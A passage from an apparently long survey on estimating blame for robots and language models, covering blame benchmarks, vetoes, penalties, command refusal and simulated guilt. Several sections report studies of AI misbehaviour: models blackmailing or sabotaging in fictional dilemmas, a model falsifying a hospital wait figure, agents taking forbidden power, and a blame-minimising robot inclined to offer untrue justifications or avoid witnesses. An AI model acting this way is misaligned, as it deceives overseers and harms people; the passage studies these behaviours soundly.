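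Language models can narrow this gap because they can work from an ordinary description of what happened, and some can also interpret images. A designer can use a language model to fill in the attribution variables and an explicit program to calculate blame from them, or ask the model for a blame estimate directly.

### Two early attempts

Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, tried to use records of past decisions to learn the numbers that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires. Their system learns how likely each outcome is after each action. It can also learn how much people value each outcome, by assuming that people choose an option more often when they expect a better result from it.

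One of the three tests used a survey about trolley problems. The switch worked only 60% of the time, but participants could also save everyone else by jumping in front of the train. The system calculated how much blame someone who flips the switch would bear for the deaths of five people on the main track. It assigned no blame when it compared flipping the switch with doing nothing, but 0.307 when it compared flipping with every alternative, because jumping would have removed the remaining 40% chance that the five would die. Most people would probably find it harsh that the system reduced the blame by only about a quarter to account for the loss of the agent's own life.

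The assumption about values is also doubtful. A second test, on a management game with over 1,000 players, showed no obvious link between how often players used a strategy and how happy they were with the result. If the hospital's porters usually took the corridor out of habit, the system would learn that visitors' falls matter little. Hammond and Belle had no measure of whether a score was correct. They checked that blame was zero where it clearly should be, and higher where they expected more.

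Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, tested language models on stories that cognitive scientists had written for experiments. In one, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on against the rules, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused this, because he broke a rule. The researchers collected 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas, and got yes-or-no answers from 25 people for each. A model matched people if it gave the same answer they did, or answered "ambiguous" where they were split. GPT-4 did best, but it matched people on only 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the dilemmas.

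The models also weighted the factors in the stories differently from people. People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means to an end, but no model clearly made this distinction. When the researchers showed an older model a few examples and asked it to label the factors, it labelled 85.5% of the causal factors and 70.9% of the moral ones correctly. Labelling is an easier task, since most factors have only two possible values, but the result suggested that a language model might be more useful for describing a case than for judging it.

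### Filling in the variables for a program

*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that divides the work this way, although it judges causation, not blame. In one of the paper's stories, Janet forgets to oil a factory machine, which is her job. Kate, from another department, notices and knows how to oil it, but does nothing, and the machine breaks down. The language model lists the events and records whether each one was a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, whether it broke a norm, whether it was deliberate, and so on. A fixed algorithm then gives the verdict. The algorithm counts Kate's inaction as a cause because it was deliberate, even though oiling the machine was not her job.

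Zhang and colleagues report that the system consistently brought language models' answers closer to people's. However, their benchmark favours the method. Of its 1,093 stories, 930 are GPT-4o rewrites of the others, and the researchers checked that their algorithm produced the official answer for every rewrite. If a language model fills in the form correctly for one of these rewrites, the algorithm will give the official answer, so the benchmark is a good test of form-filling but a weak test of the algorithm.

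For the hospital robot, the input might be: "The robot was carrying urgent medicine, and a nurse had asked it to be quick. Its camera showed a crowded corridor. A longer route was open. It took the corridor, and a visitor stepped backwards out of a doorway and fell over it." A good language model should be able to produce something like this:

| Variable | Entry | Support in the text |
|---|---|---|
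| Causality | Yes | The visitor fell over the robot |
| Intention to cause the fall | No | Nothing suggests it |
| Foreknowledge | Should have known | The camera showed a crowd |
| Coercion | No | The nurse asked for speed but did not choose the route |
| Ability to avoid the fall | Yes | A longer route was open |
| Duty to avoid the fall | Probably | None; check the hospital's rules |

The text contains no probabilities, and the designer should not use the language model to guess them, because underestimating the collision risk could send the robot into the crowd.

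### Asking for the verdict directly

The designer could instead give the language model the same text and ask whether the robot deserves no blame, a little, a moderate amount or a lot. This requires no theory or form, and the model can consider details nobody thought to list, such as the visitor being on crutches. To choose a route in advance, the robot would have to describe each option and its possible outcomes, and ask the model about each one. With only four possible answers, the corridor and the detour could easily get the same one.

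The best evidence on accuracy comes from Yu and colleagues, who tested 32 language models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame in stories. Some of the stories were invented cases of accidents, supervision and orders. The rest came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Two psychology experts answered every question on a four-level scale, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the experts agreed.

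Grok-4.3 was the best model at judging blame, choosing the experts' level 60.0% of the time. Always choosing the most common level would have been right about a third of the time. The researchers also tested an explicit rule inspired by Mao and Gratch's program. They gave it the correct values of five attribution variables, so it did not have to extract them from the stories, but it matched the experts on only 46.9% of the blame questions. On responsibility, it matched them 33.5% of the time, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5-mini, the best language model on those questions.

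Direct judgement therefore clearly outperformed the rule, but the rule is crude. It treats every variable as a yes or a no, and it has no step that accounts for a good reason, such as an urgent dose. The rule achieved 46.9% with correct values, and a language model that filled in the variables would probably do no better, so a designer who prefers an explicit program needs a better rule.

Yu and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which the language model had to discuss the five variables before answering. This was no better than letting the model reason step by step in its own way. Averaged over all the models and both kinds of question, accuracy was 41.9% when the model discussed the variables, 43.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 40.5% when it answered immediately.

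The language models were better at ranking people than at choosing the exact level of blame. Within each invented story, the correlation between Grok-4.3's ranking and the experts' averaged 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is encouraging for a robot that only needs to know which option is worst, although the models ranked people involved in one event, while the robot has to rank its own possible actions.

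Grok-4.3's judgments of responsibility matched the experts' less closely in stories that involved authority. The correlation was 0.67 in stories without a chain of command or a supervisor, 0.32 when somebody gave orders, and 0.23 when one person supervised another. A nurse telling a robot to hurry is more like the stories with authority. The characters were also all people and the judges were experts, so these figures don't show how well a language model would predict how much a nurse would blame a robot.

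For a healthcare story in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), people rated one person's responsibility for a disease at 3.94 out of 5 on average. Models that reason before answering averaged 3.91, and other models averaged 3.66. The reasoning models also matched people on the two other questions about responsibility. These results do not contradict the modest scores in Yu and colleagues' tests, because matching an average is easier than matching judgements case by case.

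### When the moral verdict affects the variables

Filling in the form is not always neutral. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes Joshua Knobe's original experiment with the profit-seeking chairman. In one version, the chairman's new programme harmed the environment, and 82% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped intentionally in the version where the programme helped the environment.

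Some language models have the same bias. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training after a model's initial training on text. Before fine-tuning, the models rated good and bad side effects as about equally intentional. Afterwards, they all rated bad side effects as more intentional, as people do.

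The language model might mark the collision as intentional partly because somebody was hurt. Human observers have the same bias, so a designer who wants to predict their judgments may welcome it. But it is a problem for a model of deserved blame, because the program would count the injury twice, once as an outcome and once as evidence of intention. The designer can check for this by changing the ending so that nobody falls and seeing whether the entry for intention changes.

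### Wording and point of view

Direct verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt. In Yu and colleagues' tests, one model, Kimi-K2.5, matched 58.5% of the experts' blame levels when the prompt named the five variables, but 49.7% when prompted to reconsider its first answer.

A model's verdict can also depend on how the story is worded. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested three kinds of change to moral dilemmas: superficial edits, a different point of view, and persuasive additions such as a narrator who condemns himself. Changing the point of view shifted verdicts systematically, even though the conflict was the same. Verdicts that spread the blame flipped 2.7 times as often as verdicts that concentrated it. Blame for the fall in the corridor could well be spread, because the visitor stepped back without looking and the nurse had asked for speed.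 The verdict might therefore depend on whether the report begins "I entered the corridor" or "The robot entered the corridor".

A language model may also judge others more harshly than itself. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models reasoning about people's professions used statistics about sex to conclude that somebody was more likely to be a man. In the same session, they then condemned another person for drawing an equivalent conclusion, calling it inaccurate and immoral. The study is about stereotypes, not accidents, but it gives a designer reason to be careful when the same language model plans the robot's route and then judges it. It is safer to describe the robot in the third person and not tell the model that it is judging its own plan.

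The designer must also decide whether to ask the model what is right or what people would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that language models favoured fairness when asked what was right, but predicted that people would act out of loyalty. Similarly, a model may give different answers to "how much blame does the robot deserve?", which suits a normative standard, and "how much would the nurse blame it?", which suits a descriptive one.

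An explicit program is more consistent in that the same entries always produce the same result. But rewording the description can still change an entry, and one changed entry can reverse the verdict. With either method, the designer should test several versions of each description and distrust a ranking that changes between them.

### Finding the mistake

An explicit program is easier to inspect than a language model's direct judgment. Suppose the language model misreads "be quick" as an order to use the corridor and marks the robot as coerced. The program would then shift the blame for the collision to the nurse. A reviewer could find the wrong entry, correct it and run the program again. If a language model judges blame directly and answers "low", the reviewer can ask for an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

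Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each attribution variable from the internal activity of five small language models. In the better models, the classifiers were nearly 90% accurate for intention and obligation. The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken a variable. In all five models, altering either intention or obligation at some of the tested layers moved the verdicts in the direction that attribution theory predicts.

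The results were weaker for foreknowledge, and weakest for control over the outcome, which affected verdicts at only a few isolated layers. Those two variables matter most for a delivery robot, because it will mostly do harm by accident. The technique also requires access to a model's internal activity, and companies that offer a model only as an online service do not usually give that access. For now, the form is a more practical way to find mistakes.

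### Recognising hazardous instructions

Tests of language models as robot planners usually concern safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents the ASIMOV benchmark, built at Google DeepMind from real injury reports from American hospitals and photographs of homes and offices. The researchers had AI models edit the photographs to create hazards without endangering anyone, for example by adding a small child beside a robot. They also had a language model write instructions for each scene. The model under test classifies an instruction as undesirable or not, and its score is how often it agrees with the benchmark's labels, many of which people checked.

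The answer often depends on the setting. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. In a case similar to the hospital one, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and is thinking of leaving without putting up warning signs.

Gemini 1.5 Pro got its highest score, 84.3%, with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that another model had generated from the hazardous scenes. It scored lower with no constitution or with one written by people. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, so current ones would probably do better.

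These tests measure whether a model recognises unsafe acts, not how well it judges blame. A model can correctly label driving into a crowd as undesirable without working out who would be at fault if somebody fell, or whether an urgent dose would justify the risk. It might also label all three of the hospital robot's options as undesirable, which would not help the robot choose. A designer could still use such a test to remove clearly dangerous options before estimating blame for the rest.

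### Whether good judges behave well

If the same language model also controls the robot, it might judge an act to be wrong and do it anyway. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and must enter the average wait for emergency patients, which is 38 minutes. If the figure is below 30, the hospital will get a bonus that would pay for three jobs, including Dana's. The model had to say what Dana should do in one conversation, and in another it played Dana and chose from the same options. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

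In the scenarios that passed the study's screening, about one time in five this model took the action it had judged to be wrong. The model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. That difference might explain some of the gap between its judgments and its actions, but it can't explain all of it, because the gap was smaller in matching scenarios that used the same format without the pressure.

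Later training affected this gap. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained the same Llama 3.1 base model further. Meta's version had the gap, but the study detected no gap in Ai2's version, Tulu 3. Reasoning about the stakes before acting reduced the gap in both models that had it. But when obeying a written approval rule would harm someone who was not present, reasoning still made OLMo-3 more likely to obey it. A robot with a similar tendency might wait for permission to use an empty corridor while the patient gets worse.

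These were small models choosing from a list of options. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between what models judge to be right and what they do widens sharply when they act autonomously. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* found that models' own decisions followed their judgements of what was right, so the gap does not appear in every test.

Training a model on moral advice can also carry over to its conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well,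 the rate fell to about 3%.

They then tried examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. The AI in these examples never has to act, but training on them cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. This took only about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), about a twenty-eighth as many as in the largest set of similar dilemmas. But the advice had to be good. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how it should behave and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no training.

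This is good evidence that learning to reason well about other people's choices can improve a model's own choices. The researchers trained the model to give advice and did not measure its judgements of blame, so the result is not evidence that models that judge blame more accurately behave better. They tested only a limited set of situations, mostly on mid-sized and small Claude models, and do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They also say that these methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in how its training rewards it. None of the tests involved a robot, so the hospital would still need to test what its robot does in a crowded corridor when somebody tells it to hurry.

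## Choosing, refusing and explaining actions with a blame estimate

A blame estimate affects what a robot does only if a designer connects it to the software that chooses its actions. Depending on the method of connection, the same blame figures may lead the hospital robot to take the corridor or the detour.

### Removing options with a veto

With a veto, the robot discards every option whose blame estimate is above a threshold and picks the most useful of the rest. The earlier calculation gave the corridor a blameworthiness of 0.09 for a collision, the detour 0.01 and waiting 0, so a threshold of 0.05 removes the corridor. Suppose the hospital gives each option a task value for how well it gets the robot's work done, apart from any harm: 10 for the corridor, 8 for the detour and 5 for waiting. The robot would take the detour. It would do the same with any threshold between 0.01 and 0.09,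 so the designer doesn't have to justify the exact figure.

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes an ethical governor, a component that can veto a military robot's actions. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. In one simulated mission, a drone finds enemy soldiers in a zone where it is allowed to attack, and its software proposes an attack. But the soldiers are at a funeral, and the governor has a rule against attacks near cultural landmarks, which include the cemetery. It blocks the attack and reports the rule to the commander. The governor checks rules and doesn't estimate blame, but a designer could put a blame threshold at the same point in the software.

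A veto based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition always leaves at least one option if it covers only one outcome, because the option least likely to lead to that outcome has a blameworthiness of 0 for it. Adding a second outcome removes this guarantee. If the hospital also sets a threshold of 0.05 for late medicine, the robot has to discard the detour (0.08) and waiting (0.38). It has already ruled out the corridor, so it has no options left.

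In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz considers several ways to fix a veto based on a list of forbidden actions. A robot with such a list may end up doing nothing, which can also be harmful, so the programmer adds doing nothing to the list. Eventually the robot faces a situation in which every option is forbidden. It could then choose the most useful action, but its measure of usefulness may not account for harm to people. In the hospital, this fallback would send the robot down the corridor, which has the highest task value and the highest risk to visitors.

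### Subtracting blame from task value

A penalty never leaves the robot without an option. The robot calculates a total for each one and picks the highest:

total = task value − weight × blame estimate

The table uses the blame estimates from before, with collisions counted three times as heavily as late medicine.

| Option | Task value | Weighted blame | Total at weight 10 | Total at weight 20 |
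|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 0.27 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Detour | 8 | 0.11 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Waiting | 5 | 0.38 | 1.2 | −2.6 |

The corridor is worth 2 points more than the detour but has 0.16 more blame, so the robot switches to the detour when the weight on blame exceeds 2 / 0.16 = 12.5. The robot never chooses to wait, because the detour has a higher task value and less blame.

A weight of 12.5 means little to a nurse, so the designer can express it in deliveries. Because collisions count three times, a certain and easily avoidable collision would lose the robot 37.5 points at that weight, slightly less than the value of four deliveries by the corridor at 10 points each. The hospital can then debate whether sparing a visitor a fall is worth more than four prompt deliveries, and set the weight above 12.5 if it is.

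The switching point also depends on earlier choices. If collisions and late medicine counted equally, the corridor and the detour would both have a blame estimate of 0.09, and the robot would stay in the corridor at any weight. The robot's time may also count twice, once in the task values and once in the discount that reduces blame when the alternative takes longer. Without that discount, the corridor's weighted blame would be 0.30 and the robot would switch at about 10.5.

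The bigger weakness of a penalty is that enough task value can outweigh any amount of blame. In Scheutz's example, a robot finds a badly wounded person and can either carry them to hospital or call for help and wait. A utility calculation might favour waiting because carrying somebody uses a lot of energy. If a busy day raised the corridor's task value from 10 to 12, the corridor's total at weight 20 would be 6.6 and the robot would go back to it, although the visitors would be in just as much danger. A veto would still keep the robot out. A sensible compromise is to use a veto for the risks the hospital would never accept and a penalty to choose among the remaining options.

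### Counting lost trust

Briggs's reputation mechanism measures blame by how much the robot will lose from it later. In Briggs's example, Postie the delivery robot now guards sheep. If a wolf appears, Postie plans to warn the townsfolk, who will go to the field if they believe the warning. The plan works only to the extent that they think Postie is honest. Repeated false alarms make them doubt Postie's honesty, so this plan and every other plan that depends on people believing Postie will fail more often. The robot adds up the rewards it expects to lose from these failures and treats the total as the penalty for dishonesty.

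Suppose the townsfolk respond to 90% of alarms, and one more false alarm would reduce that to 80%. If Postie expects 20 more wolves and each rescue is worth 10 points, a false alarm loses 0.1 × 20 × 10 = 20 points. A correct alarm is worth 9 points on average, so Postie should stay quiet unless it is at least 69% sure it has seen a wolf. A sheep may sometimes die as a result, but this could still be the best policy for the flock because it keeps the townsfolk responding to later alarms.

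This method handles the problem of a single blame score better than the other two because it tracks which belief about the robot has weakened. Nurses might stop letting the robot near frail patients after a collision, or stop giving it urgent medicine after a late delivery.

But the method counts harm only if it makes somebody less cooperative. A visitor who falls over the robot may never return to the hospital, and the robot needs nothing from her. Her fall affects the calculation only if the nurses hear about it and mind. A robot relying on this method alone would have a reason to prefer routes with fewer witnesses. Briggs only sketches the mechanism and does not report building it.

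### When every option breaks a norm

The 2015 system by Scheutz and colleagues is meant for situations in which a veto would leave nothing. Scheutz and Malle had described the first steps the year before. They modified the Action Manager, the part of their robot software DIARC that carries out scripts, or sequences of actions that reach a goal. It works like this:

1. The Action Manager receives a script and a list of actions that are impermissible in the current context.
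2. It checks whether each action in the script is on the list.
3. If one is, it looks for a permissible alternative, and may ask the robot's planner for a completely new plan.
4. If there is no alternative, it asks a moral reasoner whether leaving the action out would be worse than performing it. If so, the robot performs the action, which stays on the list for next time. Otherwise the script fails.
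5. Throughout, it stores an execution trace, a record of the states the robot passed through, the alternatives it generated and any exceptions the moral reasoner proposed.

A designer can also forbid states, which is often easier than listing every action that could lead to them. The robot must then work out whether a planned state implies a forbidden one. Scheutz and Malle warn that this reasoning might never finish, and they did not yet know how best to limit it. The hospital robot also has the problem that being in the corridor makes a visitor's fall more likely but does not imply it.

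This system could use a blame estimate in two places. The robot could put every option whose estimated blame exceeds a threshold on the impermissible list, and the moral reasoner could compare weighted blame if every option is on the list. With thresholds of 0.05 for both collisions and late medicine, all three of the hospital robot's options would go on the list, and the reasoner would choose the detour because its weighted blame is lowest.

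The 2014 description reports no test and does not explain how the moral reasoner reaches its decision. The robot could use the trace to construct a justification, but that does not show people would accept it.

Scheutz and Malle's main example is a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. The robot must keep the person's pain as low as possible, but it must also get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the person is in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot repeatedly tries and fails to reach the supervisor, perhaps because the wireless connection is down. It knows that the medication would be appropriate and have no side effects, but it will violate an obligation whether it gives the medication or withholds it.

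One solution uses the principle that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. The robot can't get permission, so it drops the obligation to get it, gives the medication and records its reasoning for the supervisor. But this argument would also let the robot give out any drug that seemed to help whenever the network failed. A rule that requires permission exists partly for times when the robot might be wrong, and a broken connection doesn't improve the robot's judgement. Giving the medication seems right here because it is harmless.

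A blame estimate can take into account that leaving the person in pain is certain to be bad, while the medication has almost no chance of doing harm. However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula covers only outcomes that the designer has put in the model. If the designer leaves out "gave medication without permission", the robot will ignore the rule that requires permission.

### Refusing a command

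Sometimes the robot's best option is to refuse an order. People still put considerable blame on the vice president who objected to the harmful programme and then obeyed, so the hospital robot can't rely on a nurse's order to excuse it.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions a robot should check before accepting a command. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. The person giving the command must have a role that entitles them to give it, and the task must not violate a norm. The first three conditions are uncontroversial, but Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, explain why the other two are needed. A care-home robot that follows any resident who asks may leave the common room, where it is supposed to stay. A construction robot told to fetch one more plank may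 tear one off the neighbour's fence.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated their mechanism on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing near the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected nothing ahead to stand on, so it refused and gave that reason. The person repeated the command, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot agreed and walked forward.

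The promise worked because the rule against walking off an edge allows exceptions. Such exceptions are useful if the person is telling the truth, but the demonstration gives no sign that the robot checked. In the hospital, if a nurse says that somebody will clear the corridor, the robot should check its camera before lowering its estimate of the collision risk. The demonstration was a proof of concept, and its explanations depended partly on hand-written cases. Briggs and Scheutz planned systematic tests but did not report any.

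Briggs and colleagues describe a study in which a Nao robot finished building a tower of red cans and then protested when participants told it to knock the tower down. The robot appeared increasingly distressed if they insisted, and obeyed after three repeated requests. Briggs and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that refusals can dissuade people from some actions. They also cite evidence that a robot should refuse an improper command outright, because only asking for clarification may weaken the norm for the person giving the command and for anyone watching.

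The robot may have several reasons to refuse. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) tested which ones people want to hear. In the study, 97 Americans watched videos in which someone told a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Water made the command a worse norm violation than an empty cup did, and hot coffee made it worse still. Throwing was much harder for the robot than pushing. Each participant saw three of the nine commands and chose one of four refusals for each, giving 291 choices in total.

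| Reason the robot gave | Times participants preferred it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| The act would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 | 43% |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 | 4% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |

Participants wanted the moral reason nearly 90% of the time, regardless of how serious the violation was or how hard the task was. They disagreed about adding the practical reason. Some thought it weakened the moral reason, while others thought it would discourage people from asking again.

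Participants already knew what the robot could do, so they had less need for the practical reason than a new nurse might. They also generally thought all the commands were wrong, even the one with the empty cup. An order to hurry medicine through a crowd is much easier to defend, so the result may not carry over fully. The study also measured which refusals people preferred, not which ones stopped them. Still, the hospital robot should probably say that it might knock somebody over before it mentions the limits of its sensors, because a nurse who heard only about the sensors could conclude that a robot with better ones would drive into the crowd. The robot should also offer the detour.

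### Separating bad luck from a bad choice

If somebody falls over the robot anyway, a reviewer can use the execution trace to find out what the robot knew, which options it considered and why it chose the one it did. The reviewer should repeat the blame calculation with the information the robot had or should have had, leaving out the fact that somebody fell.

If the robot took the detour and its estimate of a 0.01 risk was reasonable, the fall was bad luck. If it took the corridor because a faulty bumper had led it to estimate a risk of 0.02 instead of 0.10, the choice followed correctly from a bad estimate, and engineers should fix the bumper and the estimate. If the trace shows that the robot estimated the risk correctly but chose the corridor because the hospital had set the penalty weight at 10, the robot worked as designed, and the hospital has to decide whether it gave visitors' safety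 too little weight.

Even a collision caused by bad luck can be evidence about the risk. Suppose the designer's best guess for the risk of a collision on the detour was 0.01, but there was a 10% chance that the real risk was 0.05. A collision is five times as likely at the higher risk, so one collision raises the chance that the higher figure is right to about 36%. The average estimate of the risk rises to about 0.024, and the detour's weighted blame rises from 0.11 to about 0.15. This is still well below the corridor's 0.27, so the robot should keep using the detour, but a second collision would be stronger evidence that something is wrong.

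The trace also has gaps. If the robot never detected the visitor, she won't appear in it, so the reviewer needs witnesses and the hospital's own cameras as well.

### Explaining and repairing the harm

A robot that has caused harm can explain what happened ("the floor was wet and I could not stop in time") or justify its choice ("I took the shorter route because a patient urgently needed the medicine"). Hanson and colleagues cite an experiment by Malle and Phillips in which robots faced moral dilemmas. Justifications that appealed to moral principles preserved trust and reduced blame, while accurate causal explanations did not.

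This gives a robot that minimises blame a reason to offer a moral justification whether or not it is true. The designer should therefore generate the justification from the trace and test it. If rerunning the decision with a routine parcel also sends the robot down the corridor, the patient's need did not change the choice, and the robot should not cite it. The same test would catch a true but misleading excuse, such as a sensor fault that had no effect on the choice.

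The robot also has to deal with the harm by stopping, calling somebody to help the visitor, and telling the ward that the medicine will be late so that a porter can take over. Calling for help should not depend on the blame estimate, because a visitor who falls through bad luck needs just as much help. Afterwards, it may be useful for the robot to explain what happened. Hanson and colleagues cite research in which robots that explained their failures repaired more trust than robots that denied them or only apologised.

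*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes language-model agents that had to share electrical power and could take more from a forbidden grid. Some had a simulated hormone system in which guilt raised their cortisol level. These agents also used the forbidden grid under pressure, but afterwards they apologised and tried to make amends. One invited the others to a discussion, and another tried to transfer some of its own power to them. The agents mention their cortisol level when they explain themselves, so they may only be acting out a role based on that number. In these examples, the guilt came too late to prevent the forbidden act.

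### Restricting a robot after it causes harm

Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam's *An ethical adaptor* (2009) uses simulated guilt to limit what a robot can do later. The guilt is only a number in the robot's software, and the researchers do not suggest that the robot feels anything. Arkin and colleagues later explained the method in detail for a simulated pilotless military helicopter.

Before it fires, the robot estimates how much unintended damage the weapon will do. Afterwards, it estimates the actual damage from its own sensors and reports from people on the ground. If the actual damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set amount, guilt increases. Criticism from operators can also increase it. The formula comes from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck:

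guilt added = a × (β − θ)

Here β measures how serious the incident was. The robot calculates it by multiplying each type of damage by a weight and adding the results, along with an adjustment from the operator. The threshold θ is set for the robot before the mission. The factor a is 1 for a mission of low military importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

In the example, the helicopter predicts no harm to civilians and drops a guided bomb. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a nearby building. The mission has medium importance, and the calculation leaves out θ and the operator's adjustment.

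| Type of damage | Amount | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the target's importance allows | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The contributions add up to 77, and 0.75 × 77 = 57.75. (Code needs to handle the first row separately, because most computers do not return 0 for zero times infinity.) The amounts of 1 in the last two rows measure how much the robot underestimated the damage.

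Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. A guilt level of 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs, so the helicopter attacks its next target with missiles. The missiles also kill more civilians than it predicted, so guilt reaches the maximum of 100 and the helicopter loses all its weapons, though it can still carry out reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission, and only a review afterwards or an operator who accepts responsibility can restore the weapons. Arkin and colleagues had not yet built the review component. They chose all the numbers arbitrarily and present the simulation as a proof of concept.

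The adaptor usefully makes the robot less dangerous after a mistake, even if nobody yet knows what went wrong. But the same damage would have added only 38.5 points on a mission of high importance, which might have left the bombs available. Calling a mission important therefore allows the robot to do more unexpected harm before it loses its weapons. A hospital that copied this feature would tolerate the most unexpected harm from its robot on urgent deliveries, when the reason to take risks is strongest.

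The adaptor also penalises the robot more for underestimating harm than for causing it. If the robot had correctly predicted both deaths, its own assessment would have added no guilt for them. A robot could keep its guilt low by always predicting heavy damage, though the governor would then be more likely to block the attack.

A hospital could use the same approach by barring the robot from crowded corridors after one unexpected collision, lowering its top speed after another, and then requiring a human escort. But patients go without medicine if a hospital robot stops delivering, while a military robot can stop firing without directly hurting anyone. If the restrictions leave the robot able only to wait, the chance of late medicine is 0.40, so a porter would have to take over the urgent deliveries.

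Guilt that never falls is also unsuitable for a robot that works for years. If the risk of collision is 0.01 each time the robot takes the detour, it will have about 10 collisions in 1,000 trips even if every choice is right. The adaptor would eventually shut down a robot that had only been unlucky. The hospital could instead compare the number of collisions with the number it expected, and restrict the robot only when the excess is too large to be chance.

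### Later work on simulated guilt

*Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) proposes using the guilt formula for other emotions, beginning with empathy. The robots would help older people sort pills, or would play games with children and might lose on purpose if the child seemed upset. The emotional state would determine whether the robot followed a utilitarian, Kantian or duty-based recommendation when these conflicted. The paper sets out a research plan and reports no results.

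Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to replace arbitrary weights with one based on human data. They used data from an existing experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for both themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their own happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. They used this estimate, 1.118, as the weight on a guilt penalty for two software agents playing a similar game.

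During training, an agent that chose the lottery for both players lost reward if its partner received less than the lottery's average payout. The penalty was the shortfall multiplied by the weight, 1.118. The same choice brought no penalty if the partner won, but this luck averages out over thousands of rounds. If a bad result is typically 15 points below average and happens half the time, the average penalty is 1.118 × 15 / 2, or about 8.4 points. The agent should therefore learn to choose the lottery only if its average payout exceeds the safe payment by at least that much. Luck may not average out for Arkin and Ulam's adaptor, because it can disable a weapon after a single unlucky result.

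People chose the safe payment for themselves and a partner 48.4% of the time. Agents with the guilt weight estimated from human data, 1.118, did so 45.9% of the time, compared with 39.8% at a weight of 1, 15.0% at 0.5 and 10.1% with no guilt. The close match with people could easily be luck, because the estimate has a standard error of 7.39, is not statistically significant (p = 0.44), and is compatible with a weight of 0 or 10. Mehta and Shah also trained the agents with only one random seed for each weight, so it is hard to tell whether the small difference between the results at 1 and 1.118 would appear again.

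The experiment shows that the size of a guilt penalty can greatly change what agents learn to do. However, human behaviour may not be the right target. An agent that matched people perfectly would gamble with its partner's money more than half the time, and a hospital might reasonably want its robot to take fewer risks with visitors than a typical person would.

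## Sharing blame with other agents

The calculations so far treat everyone except the hospital robot as part of the environment. Suppose the hospital buys a second delivery robot, and each robot can save time between jobs by parking in front of a fire exit. One robot is enough to block the exit. Each robot thinks the other will park there with probability 0.95, so staying away would lower the chance of a blocked exit only from 1 to 0.95. Leaving costs aside, each robot's blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is 0.05. Both robots park, and nobody can use the exit, although together they could easily have kept it clear.

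Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner knew that their definition had this problem. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) illustrates it with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman is almost sure that ten others will overfish, so he overfishes too, and his blameworthiness is close to 0. Nobody can fault his belief, because his prediction came true.

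### Scoring the group and dividing the result

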